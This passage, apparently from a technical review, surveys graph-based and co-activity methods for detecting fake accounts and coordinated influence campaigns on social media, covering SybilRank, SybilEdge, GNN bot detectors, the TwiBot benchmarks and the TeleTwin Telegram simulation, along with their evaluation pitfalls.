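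People may have become warier since 2011, although fake accounts that can hold a conversation may also have become better at winning them over. The low acceptance rate is still useful evidence, because a platform can see how often people turn an account down. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013), by two of SybilRank's designers, acknowledges that sybils can evade graph-based defences by gaining many links to real users, and proposes also using this kind of negative feedback from users.

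### Real networks mix slowly

Trust also has to reach all the real accounts before the process stops. The *mixing time* of a network is the number of steps after which a random walk's position hardly depends on where it started. SybilLimit found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough on samples of three real networks with up to nearly a million accounts.

Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured this directly in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* and found much longer times. Even by a loose standard of closeness, samples from Facebook, YouTube and a network of computer science co-authors needed roughly 100 to 400 steps, and the blogging site LiveJournal needed 1,500 to 2,500. They also point out that SybilLimit's designers had removed accounts with few links from their samples, which makes a network mix faster. The step counts above are for the worst starting points. Walks from most accounts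 settle sooner, but still need more than 10 or 15 steps.

Slow mixing harms real people more than it helps fakes. For example, a community of recent immigrants may mostly befriend each other and have few links to anyone else. If none of them is a seed, little trust reaches them in 24 steps, and they rank near the bottom of the list with the sybils. This method cannot distinguish a secluded real community from a fake one, because both have many links among their members and few to outsiders.

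Mohaisen and colleagues found slow mixing especially in networks whose links require people to know each other in person. This is a problem for sybil defence, because trust spreads slowly along the links that are hard for an operator to get. Looser links spread trust faster, but strangers accept them more readily.

SybilRank puts seeds in every large community so that trust has less far to travel. In a simulation of five weakly connected communities, Cao and colleagues got better rankings by spreading 50 seeds across all five than by putting them all in one. They also argue that the real accounts don't have to mix fast, as long as they mix faster than the whole network with the fakes included. This is reasonable for large communities, but a company can't put seeds in every small one, and the staff who choose the seeds have to judge each one without help from the graph.

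### Predicting who will befriend a fake

Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015), in *Íntegro*, assume that fake accounts will befriend real users, and they try to predict which ones. They call real users who have accepted a fake's friend request *victims*. An operator controls how a fake account behaves but not how its victims behave, so a classifier for victims should be harder to fool than one for fakes.

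Íntegro's classifier uses information that takes little computation to extract, such as a user's number of friends and the time since their last profile update. Given a random victim and a random non-victim, it would correctly identify the victim 76% of the time at Tuenti and 70% of the time on Facebook. Íntegro then gives less weight to every link of a likely victim and spreads trust much as SybilRank does, but sends more along heavier links. Its guarantee depends on the total weight of the attack edges instead of their number.

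If the weighting cut each attack edge in the network with 2,000 of them to a tenth of an ordinary link, about 1.1% of the trust would cross at each step instead of 10%. After ten steps, the fake side would have about 10% of the trust instead of 45%. Real classifiers are much less precise than this, and they also reduce the weight of victims' genuine friendships.

In February 2014 Boshmaf and colleagues compared Íntegro and SybilRank on Tuenti's graph of daily active users. In the lowest-ranked 20,000 accounts, Íntegro's precision was 95% and SybilRank's was 43%. Each figure comes from a check of 100 accounts, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

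SybilRank did much worse in 2014 than in 2011 partly because the 2011 trial was easier. In that trial, Cao and colleagues removed excess links from accounts with more than 800 friends, some of which were fakes that had befriended many people. They also included dormant accounts, while the 2014 test covered only active ones. Many of the fakes that SybilRank ranked too high in 2014 had more than 300 friends, compared with an average of 254 on Tuenti.

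Íntegro shares two limitations with SybilRank. Both need mutual links, so neither can use a follow graph as it stands. Both also have to leave out recent accounts, because a real newcomer with few friends looks like a fake. Boshmaf and colleagues left out accounts created in the previous 30 days. When they checked 100 of these, six were fake, and one of the six already had 103 victims.

### Facebook's methods for new accounts

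*Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) describes Facebook's SybilEdge, which was designed to detect fake accounts that are less than a week old or have sent fewer than 50 friend requests. Facebook already had reliable labels, real or fake, for most of its active users, so it could work out how each established user treats requests from real and fake accounts instead of starting from a few seed accounts.

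SybilEdge evaluates a new account by whom it tries to befriend and how those people respond. Some users receive a disproportionate share of fake accounts' requests, and 65% of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to receive a request from one kind of account, real or fake, as from the other. More than a third of users were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept one kind as the other, and some were eight times as likely to accept a request from a real account as from a fake one.

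The calculation updates a starting probability with each request. Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, or odds of 1 to 19. A new account sends requests to five people, each twice as likely to get a request from a fake account as from a real one. The odds double five times, to 32 to 19, or about 63%. If one of the five accepts the request, and that person accepts real users eight times as readily as fakes, the odds fall to 4 to 19, or about 17%. The actual method also gives more weight to people Facebook has more evidence about.

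In tests on Facebook's network, SybilEdge ranked a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one more than 90% of the time, even for accounts that had sent only a few requests. Its advantage is that it doesn't treat an attack edge as good evidence merely because the edge exists. It gives little weight to a friendship with someone who accepts everybody and a lot to a refusal from a careful person. But only the platform can see refusals, and sites where anyone can follow anyone may have none.

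Deep Entity Classification, which Facebook researchers described in 2021, uses more of an account's surroundings. It feeds a neural network the properties and behaviour of the account's neighbours and of their neighbours, which are harder to fake than a profile. The network is trained on both human and automatic labels. The GNN detectors in the next section also use information from an account's neighbours.

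### What is known of current use

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the large platforms rely on trust propagation today, because companies do not want to help operators of fake accounts by describing their defences. For security reasons, Yang and colleagues left out how their Renren detector adjusted its thresholds, and Boshmaf and colleagues signed a non-disclosure agreement with Tuenti.

Graph analysis was only one layer of Facebook's defences. Breuer and colleagues report that Facebook disabled more than 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, most of them at registration or within minutes of it, before they had any friends to analyse. Facebook used graph methods to find the fakes that got through, which still made up about 5% of monthly active users.

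Ultipa's documentation describes SybilRank as a built-in algorithm in the company's graph database, though this doesn't show that any social network uses it. An outside investigator could run it on a public follow graph by keeping only mutual follows. On Bluesky, trust would then never reach the 13.6 million accounts that nobody follows, many of which probably belong to real people who only read.

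## Classifying accounts by their neighbours

Trust tracing uses the links between accounts and a small set of accounts known to be real. A *graph neural network* (GNN) also uses features of each account, such as its age, posts and number of followers. It learns how much weight to give each feature by training on thousands of accounts already labelled "bot" or "human". Because it classifies an account partly by its neighbours, weak evidence about several connected accounts can add up.

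### From profile to verdict

*BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) describes a Twitter bot detector that researchers still use for comparison. It first turns each account into a list of numbers. A language model converts the profile description and tweets into numbers that reflect their meaning. The list also includes six counts (followers, accounts followed, likes, posts, days active and characters in the screen name) and eleven yes-or-no facts, such as whether Twitter has verified the account and whether it still has the default profile picture.

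The next step is *message passing*. In each round, every account receives its neighbours' lists and combines them with its own to form a new list. BotRGCN treats the accounts someone follows and the accounts that follow them as two separate groups:

new list = *A* × own list + *B* × average list of accounts followed + *C* × average list of followers

Training sets the weights in tables *A*, *B* and *C*. Separate tables make sense because an operator can freely choose only the first group. Feng and colleagues chose two rounds, after which an account's list reflects accounts up to two links away. A last step converts the list into the probabilities that the account is a bot or a human, which add up to 1.

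During training, the program compares these probabilities with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The labels came from TwiBot-20, a benchmark with 229,580 accounts, of which crowdworkers and simple rules had labelled 11,826. The unlabelled accounts still send messages to their neighbours in the graph. The labels mark bots, not sybils, so a detector trained on them may well miss a fake account that a person runs by hand.

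BotRGCN classified 84.6% of TwiBot-20's test accounts correctly, compared with 81.9% for a much simpler classifier that used basic profile data and no links. The gain may be small partly because the graph has only about two links per account. A successor, described in *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers* (2021), replaces BotRGCN's plain averages with *attention*, learned weights that let some neighbours count more than others. It applies attention first within each type of link and then across types.

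### One round by hand

In a simple version of message passing, each account has a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and its new score is half its current score plus half its neighbours' average. An account at 0.8 with four neighbours at 0.8 stays at 0.8, since 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If one neighbour's score is 0 instead, the neighbours' average drops to 0.6 and the account's score falls to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

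The method is most useful for borderline accounts. Suppose the detector flags anything above 0.5. A well-disguised bot that scores 0.45 by itself would be missed, but four neighbours at 0.8 raise its score to 0.625. Links to real people lower a score. If all four neighbours of an account at 0.8 score 0, it drops to 0.4 and is not flagged. The method can also flag real people. Someone at 0.2 whose neighbours average 0.9, perhaps because spam accounts make up most of a small following, rises to 0.55.

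More rounds do not fix this. If two accounts at 0.8 and 0 are linked only to each other, both score 0.4 after one round and can no longer be told apart. Liu, Li and colleagues found in *BotCF* (2025) that BotRGCN's results got clearly worse at five rounds, which they attribute to this kind of blurring. SybilRank has to stop early for a similar reason.

### When bots link to people

The toy rule depends on homophily, the tendency of accounts to link to others of the same kind. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery*, measured it as the share of links that join two accounts with the same label. It was 92% in MGTAB, another Twitter benchmark, but only 53% in TwiBot-20. Because 56% of TwiBot-20's labelled accounts are bots, random links would give about 51%, so knowing that an account's neighbour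 is a bot is almost no help in classifying the account. In MGTAB, random links would give about 61%, so neighbours are far more informative there.

A real GNN is more flexible than the toy rule. If neighbours are misleading, training can shrink the weights on them or make those weights negative. But the GNN uses the same weights for every account, so it cannot easily rely on neighbours when classifying a bot in a dense ring and discount them when classifying a bot that connects with real people.

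BotHP, a detector by He and colleagues, handles this by keeping two descriptions of each account, one from message passing and one that ignores the neighbours. In the toy example, the classifier would receive both the account's own 0.8 and its neighbours' 0, instead of a single 0.4, and could learn that this mismatch is suspicious. BotHP also groups similar accounts, wherever they sit in the graph, to catch bots that an operator has scattered among different communities.

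On TwiBot-20, BotHP reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for the GNN it builds on. On MGTAB, it reached 91.5%, compared with 89.8%. When He and colleagues removed the half of the model that uses neighbours, accuracy fell to 85.6% on TwiBot-20 and 87.3% on MGTAB. Using neighbours therefore added about two percentage points on TwiBot-20, where links carry little information, and four on MGTAB, where they carry a lot. On TwiBot-20, the version without neighbours was still more accurate than two standard GNNs.

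*HW-GNN* (2025) belongs to a family of detectors that treat account features as a signal spread over the graph. To handle misleading links, these detectors use filters that preserve sharp differences between neighbours. Averaging suppresses those differences, which help reveal the bots when many of them link to people. *RABot* (2026) alters the graph used in training to cope with noisy links and unequal numbers of bots and humans. Adding it to GAT, a standard GNN with attention, raised accuracy on TwiBot-20 from about 80% to 84%.

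### The TwiBot-22 benchmark

*TwiBot-22* (2022), by Feng, Tan and colleagues in the group behind BotRGCN, is the largest public test of these methods. Its dataset contains a million Twitter accounts, 139,943 of them labelled as bots, and 88 million tweets. The researchers started from the account of NeurIPS, an AI conference, and worked outward through follow relationships, choosing accounts that differed in age, popularity and activity.

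Nearly all of the dataset's 170 million links join accounts to their tweets or tweets to hashtags. Only about 3.7 million are follows, fewer than four per account. Liu and colleagues describe all 170 million as "following relationships", which greatly overstates how connected the accounts are.

To label a million accounts, Feng and colleagues had bot researchers label 1,000 by hand, with five judging each account, and trained seven classifiers on 800 of these. They added eight simple rules, such as looking for spam keywords, and combined the results using software that estimates how reliable each source of labels is. The final labels matched the researchers' labels on 90.5% of the 200 accounts held back for testing. At that rate, about 95,000 of the million labels would be wrong, which is a lot compared with the dataset's 140,000 bots. Even a perfect detector would score only about 90% against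 these labels.

The TwiBot-22 paper compared 35 detection methods on nine datasets. The five most accurate methods on TwiBot-20 and the five most accurate on TwiBot-22 all used the graph, with BotRGCN first on TwiBot-22 at 79.7%. TwiBot-22's labels weaken this evidence for GNNs, because three of the seven classifiers that helped produce them were GNNs. One of the three used the same architecture as BotRGCN and encoded accounts in the same way, so BotRGCN was partly trained to reproduce the output of a similar model. Only three of the nine datasets include the links that most GNNs need.

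The ranking also changes with the measure. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, *recall* is the share of bots that the detector flags, and the *F1 score* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On TwiBot-22, a method that uses profile and tweet features but no graph had the best F1 score, 0.587, compared with 0.575 for BotRGCN.

To measure what the graph contributes, Feng and colleagues removed it from six methods. BotRGCN's accuracy on TwiBot-22 fell from 79.7% to 75.4%, and its F1 score from 0.575 to 0.412. Across all twelve cases, the F1 score fell without the graph, but accuracy rose slightly in two, although Feng and colleagues write that every method got worse.

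A fairer test uses only accounts that people labelled. The appendix to *TwiBot-22* (2022) reports such a test on the 1,000 expert-labelled accounts, where BotRGCN had a precision of 80% and a recall of 56%. On a second set of 500 accounts, its precision fell to 67% and its recall to 47%, so it missed about half of the bots. GAT classified 91% of the 1,000 accounts correctly but found only 37% of the bots. GAT's figures imply that about 89% of the accounts were human, so labelling every account human would have been nearly as accurate.

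### What a better score is worth

A detector that uses two rounds of message passing draws only on accounts within two links of the one it is classifying. To include information about the wider network, Liu and colleagues' recent detector, BotCF, first runs a community-finding algorithm on the whole graph and adds each account's community memberships to its features. They report accuracies of 86.53% on TwiBot-20, 81.33% on TwiBot-22 and 98.21% on Cresci-2015, an older dataset of purchased fake followers and verified humans. In their tests, BotRGCN scored 84.67%, 79.66% and 96.52% on the same datasets.

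These gains amount to few accounts. Liu and colleagues tested on a tenth of each dataset, about 1,180 labelled accounts for TwiBot-20. BotCF's 1.86-point lead there is equivalent to 22 accounts. Its 0.47-point lead over the best rival on Cresci-2015 is equivalent to two or three.

Differences in setup can easily change accuracy by more than that. Three teams that ran GAT on TwiBot-20 reported accuracies of about 80%, 83% and 85%. *CSC* (2026), which compares detectors within one common setup, had to replace BotCF's community-finding step because it does not scale to the full TwiBot-22 graph. *CSC* also warns that results on TwiBot-22 are sensitive to the threshold for calling an account a bot.

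### Why scores differ between datasets

BotRGCN's F1 scores on Cresci-2015, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 were 0.97, 0.87 and 0.58. Part of the drop comes from the falling share of bots. Bots make up 63% of Cresci-2015 and 56% of TwiBot-20. They make up only 14% of TwiBot-22, but about 29% of its test accounts appear to be bots, because one method that flagged almost no accounts was still right 70.6% of the time. A detector that called every account a bot would get F1 scores of about 0.77, 0.72 and 0.45 on the three datasets.

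The way researchers collected the accounts matters more. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) looked for the simplest rules that would separate bots from humans in popular datasets. On cresci-2017, a single yes-or-no question was 98% accurate. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", because the human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters, which had found people through their earthquake tweets.

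Checking only whether Twitter had verified an account classifies the accounts in TwiBot-20 with 82% accuracy. The dataset's creators started from well-known users, whose contacts were often verified too, and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. BotRGCN uses verified status as an input, and Feng and colleagues found that the group of yes-or-no features containing it contributed most to their detector's performance. Most of BotRGCN's 84.6% accuracy may therefore come from this labelling rule. An operator could defeat the rule without imitating human friendships, and a platform would unintentionally break it by changing who gets verified.

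Hays and colleagues then trained classifiers on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. With TwiBot-20 left out, accuracy fell from 80% on familiar data to 52%. Accuracy held up mainly where the remaining datasets shared accounts or collection methods with the missing one. The test shows that "bot" means something different in each dataset. Simple rules could even tell which of seven datasets a spam bot came from, with 97% accuracy. The classifiers used only four counts, such as followers and tweets, so the results may not carry over to GNNs.

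In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), several of whom built the datasets or tools under criticism, argue that it is unfair to compare a rule fitted to one dataset with a general-purpose detector. They also argue that verification should not be used as a clue, because the dataset's creators used it to assign labels. They further object that Hays and colleagues drew conclusions about bot detection as a whole after testing only detectors trained on labelled accounts. Methods that look for groups acting alike, without labels, may not share the weakness.

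The last objection is fair, but the others don't show that the benchmark scores are reliable. Hays and colleagues say they don't propose their rules as detectors. If a one-question rule shouldn't use verification as a clue, neither should BotRGCN, which uses it on the same data. Cresci and colleagues accept that simple rules can expose biases in datasets, and that success on held-back accounts from a known dataset is only a stand-in for success on unknown bots.

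Tests within a single dataset give similar results. He et al. divided MGTAB into ten communities, trained on one and tested on the others, and found that GNNs trained only on labelled accounts did much worse outside their home community. BotHP, which first trains on all the communities without labels, improved average accuracy by only 1.7 points over the GNN it builds on. In a similar test on TwiBot-22 by Feng et al., BotRGCN adapted best, but GAT adapted worse than an older method that doesn't use a graph. Feng et al. finished collecting TwiBot-22 in March 2022, so a good score on it is no evidence that a detector works on networks generated by newer models.

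### Flagging one account in a hundred

Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts are fake. A detector with 90% recall flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fake accounts. If it also flags 5% of the 990,000 real accounts, it produces 49,500 false alarms. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged accounts are fake, so precision is about 15%.

Finding more fakes would barely improve precision, since even perfect recall would raise it only to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 990 false alarms and raise precision to 90%. A stricter threshold usually lowers recall too, but the trade can be worth it. With 50% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, precision would still be 83%, although the detector would miss 5,000 fakes.

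BotCF's published results on TwiBot-22 imply a recall of about 47% and a false alarm rate of about 6%. The same detector would have very different precision depending on how common bots are:

| Share of accounts that are bots | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test sample) | 89% |
| 29% (TwiBot-22's test accounts) | 76% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 1% | 7% |

Balanced test samples remain common. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) tests its detector on 30,000 TwiBot-22 accounts, half of them bots, and rightly cautions against comparing its results directly with BotRGCN's. Precision depends on the share of test accounts that are fake, so a reported figure needs to be recalculated for the platform where the detector will be used.

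*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) argues that false alarms have misled a whole field. Many studies counted every account above some score on Botometer, a public bot-scoring tool, as a bot, and Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that these studies mostly examined misclassified humans. Cresci and colleagues reply that this criticism dismisses a large field because of one tool, tested partly on a small set of public figures. Their reply is reasonable, but the arithmetic supports the narrower concern about treating every account above a set score as a bot. It also supports Gallwitz and Kreil's request that researchers publish the accounts they call bots, so that others can check them.

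Counting the flagged accounts in a group can mislead, because message passing links the detector's errors. At a 5% false alarm rate, a real club of 200 accounts would have about ten flagged members, so 60 flags would be strong evidence that the group was fake if the errors were independent. But if a few members look automated, perhaps because the club runs an account that posts match results, their scores raise those of everyone connected to them. As with counts of follows, the safer baseline is the number of accounts that the same detector flags in confirmed clubs.

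## Finding accounts that act together

Fake accounts do not need links to each other, and most of the sybils on Renren had none. But if an operator uses the accounts together, for example to spread a story, their actions usually overlap. *Co-activity* methods look for this overlap and ignore who follows whom. They build a *co-activity network*, a graph with an edge between two accounts if they did the same things, even if they never interacted. These methods do not train on labelled accounts, although researchers still need labels to test them.

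### From a shared trace to a group

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method, and most later work follows similar steps. The analyst first guesses how the accounts might be working together, then chooses a *trace*, a kind of action that would reveal it. To find a group promoting a website, for example, the analyst could compare the links that accounts share. Other common traces are reposts, hashtags, images, posting times and the posts an account replies to. The survey by Mannocci and colleagues also lists rarer traces, such as reporting the same account to the platform.

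The analyst then removes accounts with too little activity to compare, and draws an edge between any two that have an item in common. Popular items should count for less, because two strangers can easily share the day's biggest story. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses a common kind of formula that gives each item the weight ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a web link shared by ten has a weight of 6.9, and one shared by 5,000 has a weight of 1.1. The similarity score multiplies the two accounts' weights for each item they have in common, so the rare link counts about 40 times as much.

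Next, the analyst deletes the weaker edges and treats each cluster that remains connected as a possible group. In three of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of edges, because they preferred missing some coordinated accounts to flagging independent ones. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compares 49,333 accounts by their reposts, hashtags, web links, vocabulary and images, and uses a stricter cutoff that keeps only the strongest 1 in 100,000 edges.

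Finally, someone reads what each group posted. In a case study on protests in Hong Kong, Pacheco and colleagues found 315 accounts, out of 2,945, that kept posting the same images. These accounts formed three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. The network could not show whether any of the accounts were fake.

A cut-off that keeps the strongest 0.5% of edges will keep some even if all the accounts in the network act independently, so a surviving edge shows only that two accounts are more alike than most other pairs. To judge whether they are coordinated, the analyst also has to know how alike two independent accounts would be.

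### How much overlap chance allows

Suppose two accounts have each shared 50 of the 10,000 web links in a dataset. If both chose links at random, they would have 50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 links in common on average, and the probability of having 12 or more in common would be about 6 in 10^18. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, but even among that many, such an overlap would almost certainly not occur by chance.

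An overlap of three links is much weaker evidence of coordination. Two independent accounts have about a 1 in 500 chance of sharing three or more links, so a million accounts would produce nearly a billion such pairs by chance.

Suppose that both accounts follow the same news and choose all their links from the 100 most popular. By chance, they would have 50 × 50 / 100 = 25 links in common on average, so having 12 in common is no evidence of coordination. Real accounts fall somewhere between these two cases, so the null model for a co-activity network has to preserve how popular each item is and how active each account is.

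Silva and colleagues used data from a Cuban operation on Twitter to show how much an account's activity affects similarity scores. Two pairs of accounts had nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated how often equally active accounts would reach that similarity if they drew hashtags at random from the whole pool. The probability was below 1% for the less active pair and above 90% for the more active pair. Two accounts with 500 hashtag uses each typically had a similarity above 0.9 by chance alone. A fixed cut-off would therefore flag many accounts just because they are active.

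Passing such a test once is still weak evidence of coordination. In the Cuban data, fewer than 1% of about 800,000 connected pairs had a similarity that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, which is no more than we would expect from independent accounts. Silva and colleagues also acknowledge that their null model ignores topics and communities, so an overlap may reflect shared interests.

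### Combining several traces

An analyst rarely knows in advance which trace an operation will leave. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods on 26 known Twitter operations. Methods that relied on one trace did badly whenever the operation left little of it. Counting shared reposts, for example, failed on Iranian campaigns.

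Their own method builds a separate network for each of four traces (reposts, hashtags, mentions and web links) and then looks for groups across all four. It gives an edge more weight if the two accounts acted close together in time, so it doesn't need a fixed time window. Windows range from one second to a week in the studies surveyed by Mannocci and colleagues. The method had the best average rank on a measure of precision that ignores single-account groups, but its best group for each operation often contained only a small part of that operation.

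Simply merging the networks works poorly. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), each merged network connected at least 60% of all possible pairs of accounts, which leaves little structure to find. The researchers instead tested whether each edge within a trace could be due to chance, then counted how many traces still connected each pair.

Silva and colleagues multiply the probabilities from different traces. If two accounts' overlaps in hashtags, reposts and web links each had a 1 in 20 probability of arising by chance, the product would be 1 in 8,000. That would be the true probability of all three overlaps arising by chance only if the traces were independent, and they rarely are, because people who support a cause tend to share its hashtags, posts and web pages. Silva and colleagues therefore use the products only to rank accounts.

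The best version of the method ranked a random account from an operation above a random ordinary account 75% of the time, averaged over nine operations. The rate ranged from nearly 100% for a Venezuelan operation to 34% for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. These figures leave out accounts with too little activity to compare. In one Chinese operation, only 124 of the 699 accounts had enough.

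Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, work out when a group can be found at all. They test whether each pair of accounts acted unusually close together in time, and turn the resulting probability *p* into a score, −ln *p* − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. To find a small group of *k* accounts among *n* with a practical amount of computing, the average score within the group has to exceed about

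√*n* / (*k* − 1)

To be detectable among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average score of 1, while a group of 21 needs 5. A typical pair would then have a *p* of about 0.14 in the larger group and 0.0025 in the smaller one, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. A small operation can therefore stay hidden at a level of synchrony that would expose a large one. The formula assumes a single uniform group and independent pairs, so it is only a rough guide.

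The same study found dense groups almost everywhere. Under one of its four null models, the theory ruled out detecting the operation in six of the networks. In all six, the study's methods found a group denser than chance would produce, but they did no better than random picks at finding the operation. A dense cluster in a co-activity network is therefore not evidence of coordination by itself, just as high modularity is not evidence of a real community.

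The researchers got their best results by comparing the timing of reposts, with a median F1 score of 0.62, against 0.39 for the best earlier method. This somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the researchers gave it the size of the group it was looking for. The simplest null models worked best, although they make ordinary daily rhythms look suspicious. The researchers suggest that the known operations may be easy cases, because the platform's data may not include accounts that hid better.

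### Fans, activists and newsrooms

Many groups of real people act alike. Mannocci and colleagues point out that fans of a team or celebrity may promote them together without agreeing on a plan. Activists often plan together. Pacheco and colleagues looked for coordinated groups by comparing sequences of hashtags. The largest group they found on one day before the 2018 US midterm elections had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The posts were automated and coordinated, but people who let an app post for a cause they support are not necessarily deceiving anyone.

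News also produces false alarms. Pacheco and colleagues warn that share buttons on news websites generate identical messages. Outlets that relay the same agency reports also publish similar stories at similar times.

An analyst can rule out some of these cases with a stricter trace, such as requiring two accounts to use the same hashtag and mention the same person in one post, which independent accounts seldom do by chance. According to Mannocci and colleagues, this increases confidence but misses looser coordination. The analyst can also compare the suspicious accounts with ordinary ones that discuss the same subject. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä cite a 2025 study in which apparent evidence that different states had coordinated their operations disappeared after such a comparison.

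### Separating coordination from deceit

Mannocci and colleagues divide the work into two tasks. *Detection* means finding accounts that act together, using actions that anyone can see. *Characterisation* means working out who runs the accounts and what they want, which the operators may be hiding. The second task is harder, and researchers often approach it by calculating bot scores for the group. In the three case studies for which Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores, coordinated accounts were more likely than others to score as bots, but in two of the three, most coordinated accounts still looked human.

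Swapping usernames is more suspicious than sharing the same news stories, because real people seldom do it. Pacheco and colleagues found six Twitter accounts that took turns using seven usernames, among them @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. Some of the accounts kept changing sides, and the group appeared to be raising money from both, which supporters of either side would have no reason to do.

Even with good evidence, platforms can disagree about the same campaign. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Google and Twitter treated Spamouflage, a propaganda campaign against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement, as an influence or information operation. Reddit noted its low-quality, one-sided content but did not think it broke its rules.

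A campaign can be coordinated or deceptive without having much effect. Di Marco and colleagues compared how far coordinated accounts spread messages with how far they could have spread them from other positions in the network. In tweets about the 2019 British election, the coordinated accounts had little influence. In simulations based on state-backed operations, the accounts from several operations spread messages at least as far as the same number of accounts in central positions.

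### When the wording and timing vary

Researchers have also extended co-activity methods across platforms, including Telegram, in the run-up to the 2024 US election, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) note in *TeleTwin*. Web links are useful for this because they are the same on every platform. But most of the methods depend on identical links, hashtags or text, or on close timing, and language models make it easy to vary the text. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues already expected operators to paraphrase their messages, and hoped that the hashtags would stay the same.

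Detection methods are hard to test on Telegram. It moderates little and publishes no data on takedowns, so nobody knows which of its channels are coordinated. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel. They then built TeleTwin, a simulation of this network in which a language model writes for 100 of the channels, based on each channel's earlier posts. The simulation gets its news from real messages posted by 20 state-affiliated channels.

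The researchers invented campaigns about fictional organisations and rumours, and knew exactly which channels belonged to each. They never posted the campaigns to Telegram. They planted 20 versions among the real messages and a few inside the simulation. Each version had 5, 10 or 20 channels, which also published ordinary posts as cover. The successes came from the versions planted among the real messages.

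The table gives the results there for four standard signals. Each figure is the probability that the detector ranks a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Campaign has the trait | Campaign lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Same web link within an hour | 1.00 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
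| Similar wording | 1.00 (copied text) | 0.63–0.98 (reworded text) |

Each of the first three signals is nearly perfect for campaigns with the trait it measures, but useless for others. Finding nothing with one of them therefore rules out only one kind of campaign. Similar wording works better when posts are rewritten, but was least reliable for small campaigns and for vague claims without distinctive names.

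The fifth detector compared meaning, using a language model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It counted how often two channels made nearly the same point within six hours. For campaigns in which each channel pushed its claim four times a day, the detector scored 1.00 every time, whether the channels copied, reworded or translated the text. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis took as many top-ranked channels as the campaign had members, at least 87% belonged to the campaign.

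Quiet campaigns were much harder to find. With one vague claim per channel per day, the detector still scored 0.94 or 0.87, depending on how the channels phrased the claim. But on average only one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign in the first case, and fewer than one in the second. The scores were high because the detector ranked campaign channels above most ordinary ones, but it ranked them below the ordinary channels that most resembled each other.

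To catch 80% of the harder quiet campaign, the detector had to flag about 17% of the ordinary channels. Because only about one in twenty channels in the test belonged to the campaign, this meant roughly 32 false alarms for eight correct detections, a precision of about 20%. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 29% of those relaying open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were very small, with only eight Israeli channels, but the pattern makes sense because aggregators that draw on the same sources repeat each other. A platform that lowered its threshold to catch quiet campaigns would probably remove some political communities much more often than others.

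Every detector failed in the simulation. The detector that compared meaning scored between 0.57 and 0.61, even for a type of campaign it had found perfectly among real messages. This was partly because the campaign channels published more ordinary posts in the simulation, but more because the simulated channels sounded alike. With no campaign present, the typical channel's coordination score was 6.1 in the simulation and 0.14 in the real data, so every channel seemed to be coordinating.

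The TeleTwin simulation reproduced some of Telegram's behaviour. Its daily volume of posts about the conflict closely tracked the real volume (correlation 0.86), although the simulated channels were given no information that a war had begun. But a simple classifier could tell its posts from real ones with a score of 0.96. A detector's failure in this simulation is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on Telegram today, though detectors could fail in the same way on real platforms if language models come to write much of what ordinary users post.

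The tests on real messages have limits too. The campaign channels were new and the researchers observed them for only two weeks, while real operations often use older accounts. The model that wrote the posts and the one that compared their meanings are both old by late 2026, and newer models could make such campaigns easier or harder to detect.

When ordinary channels in the simulation could see the campaign's posts, some began to repeat its claims in their own words. In each run of one campaign, 15 channels did this, and the detector wrongly flagged 11 of them as part of the campaign. Better language models may not solve this problem, because a channel that a campaign has persuaded looks much like one that the campaign runs when judged by content alone. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest also using each account's history and the direction in which claims spread, since a persuaded channel repeats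 a claim only after seeing it.

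## Testing a detector against generated networks

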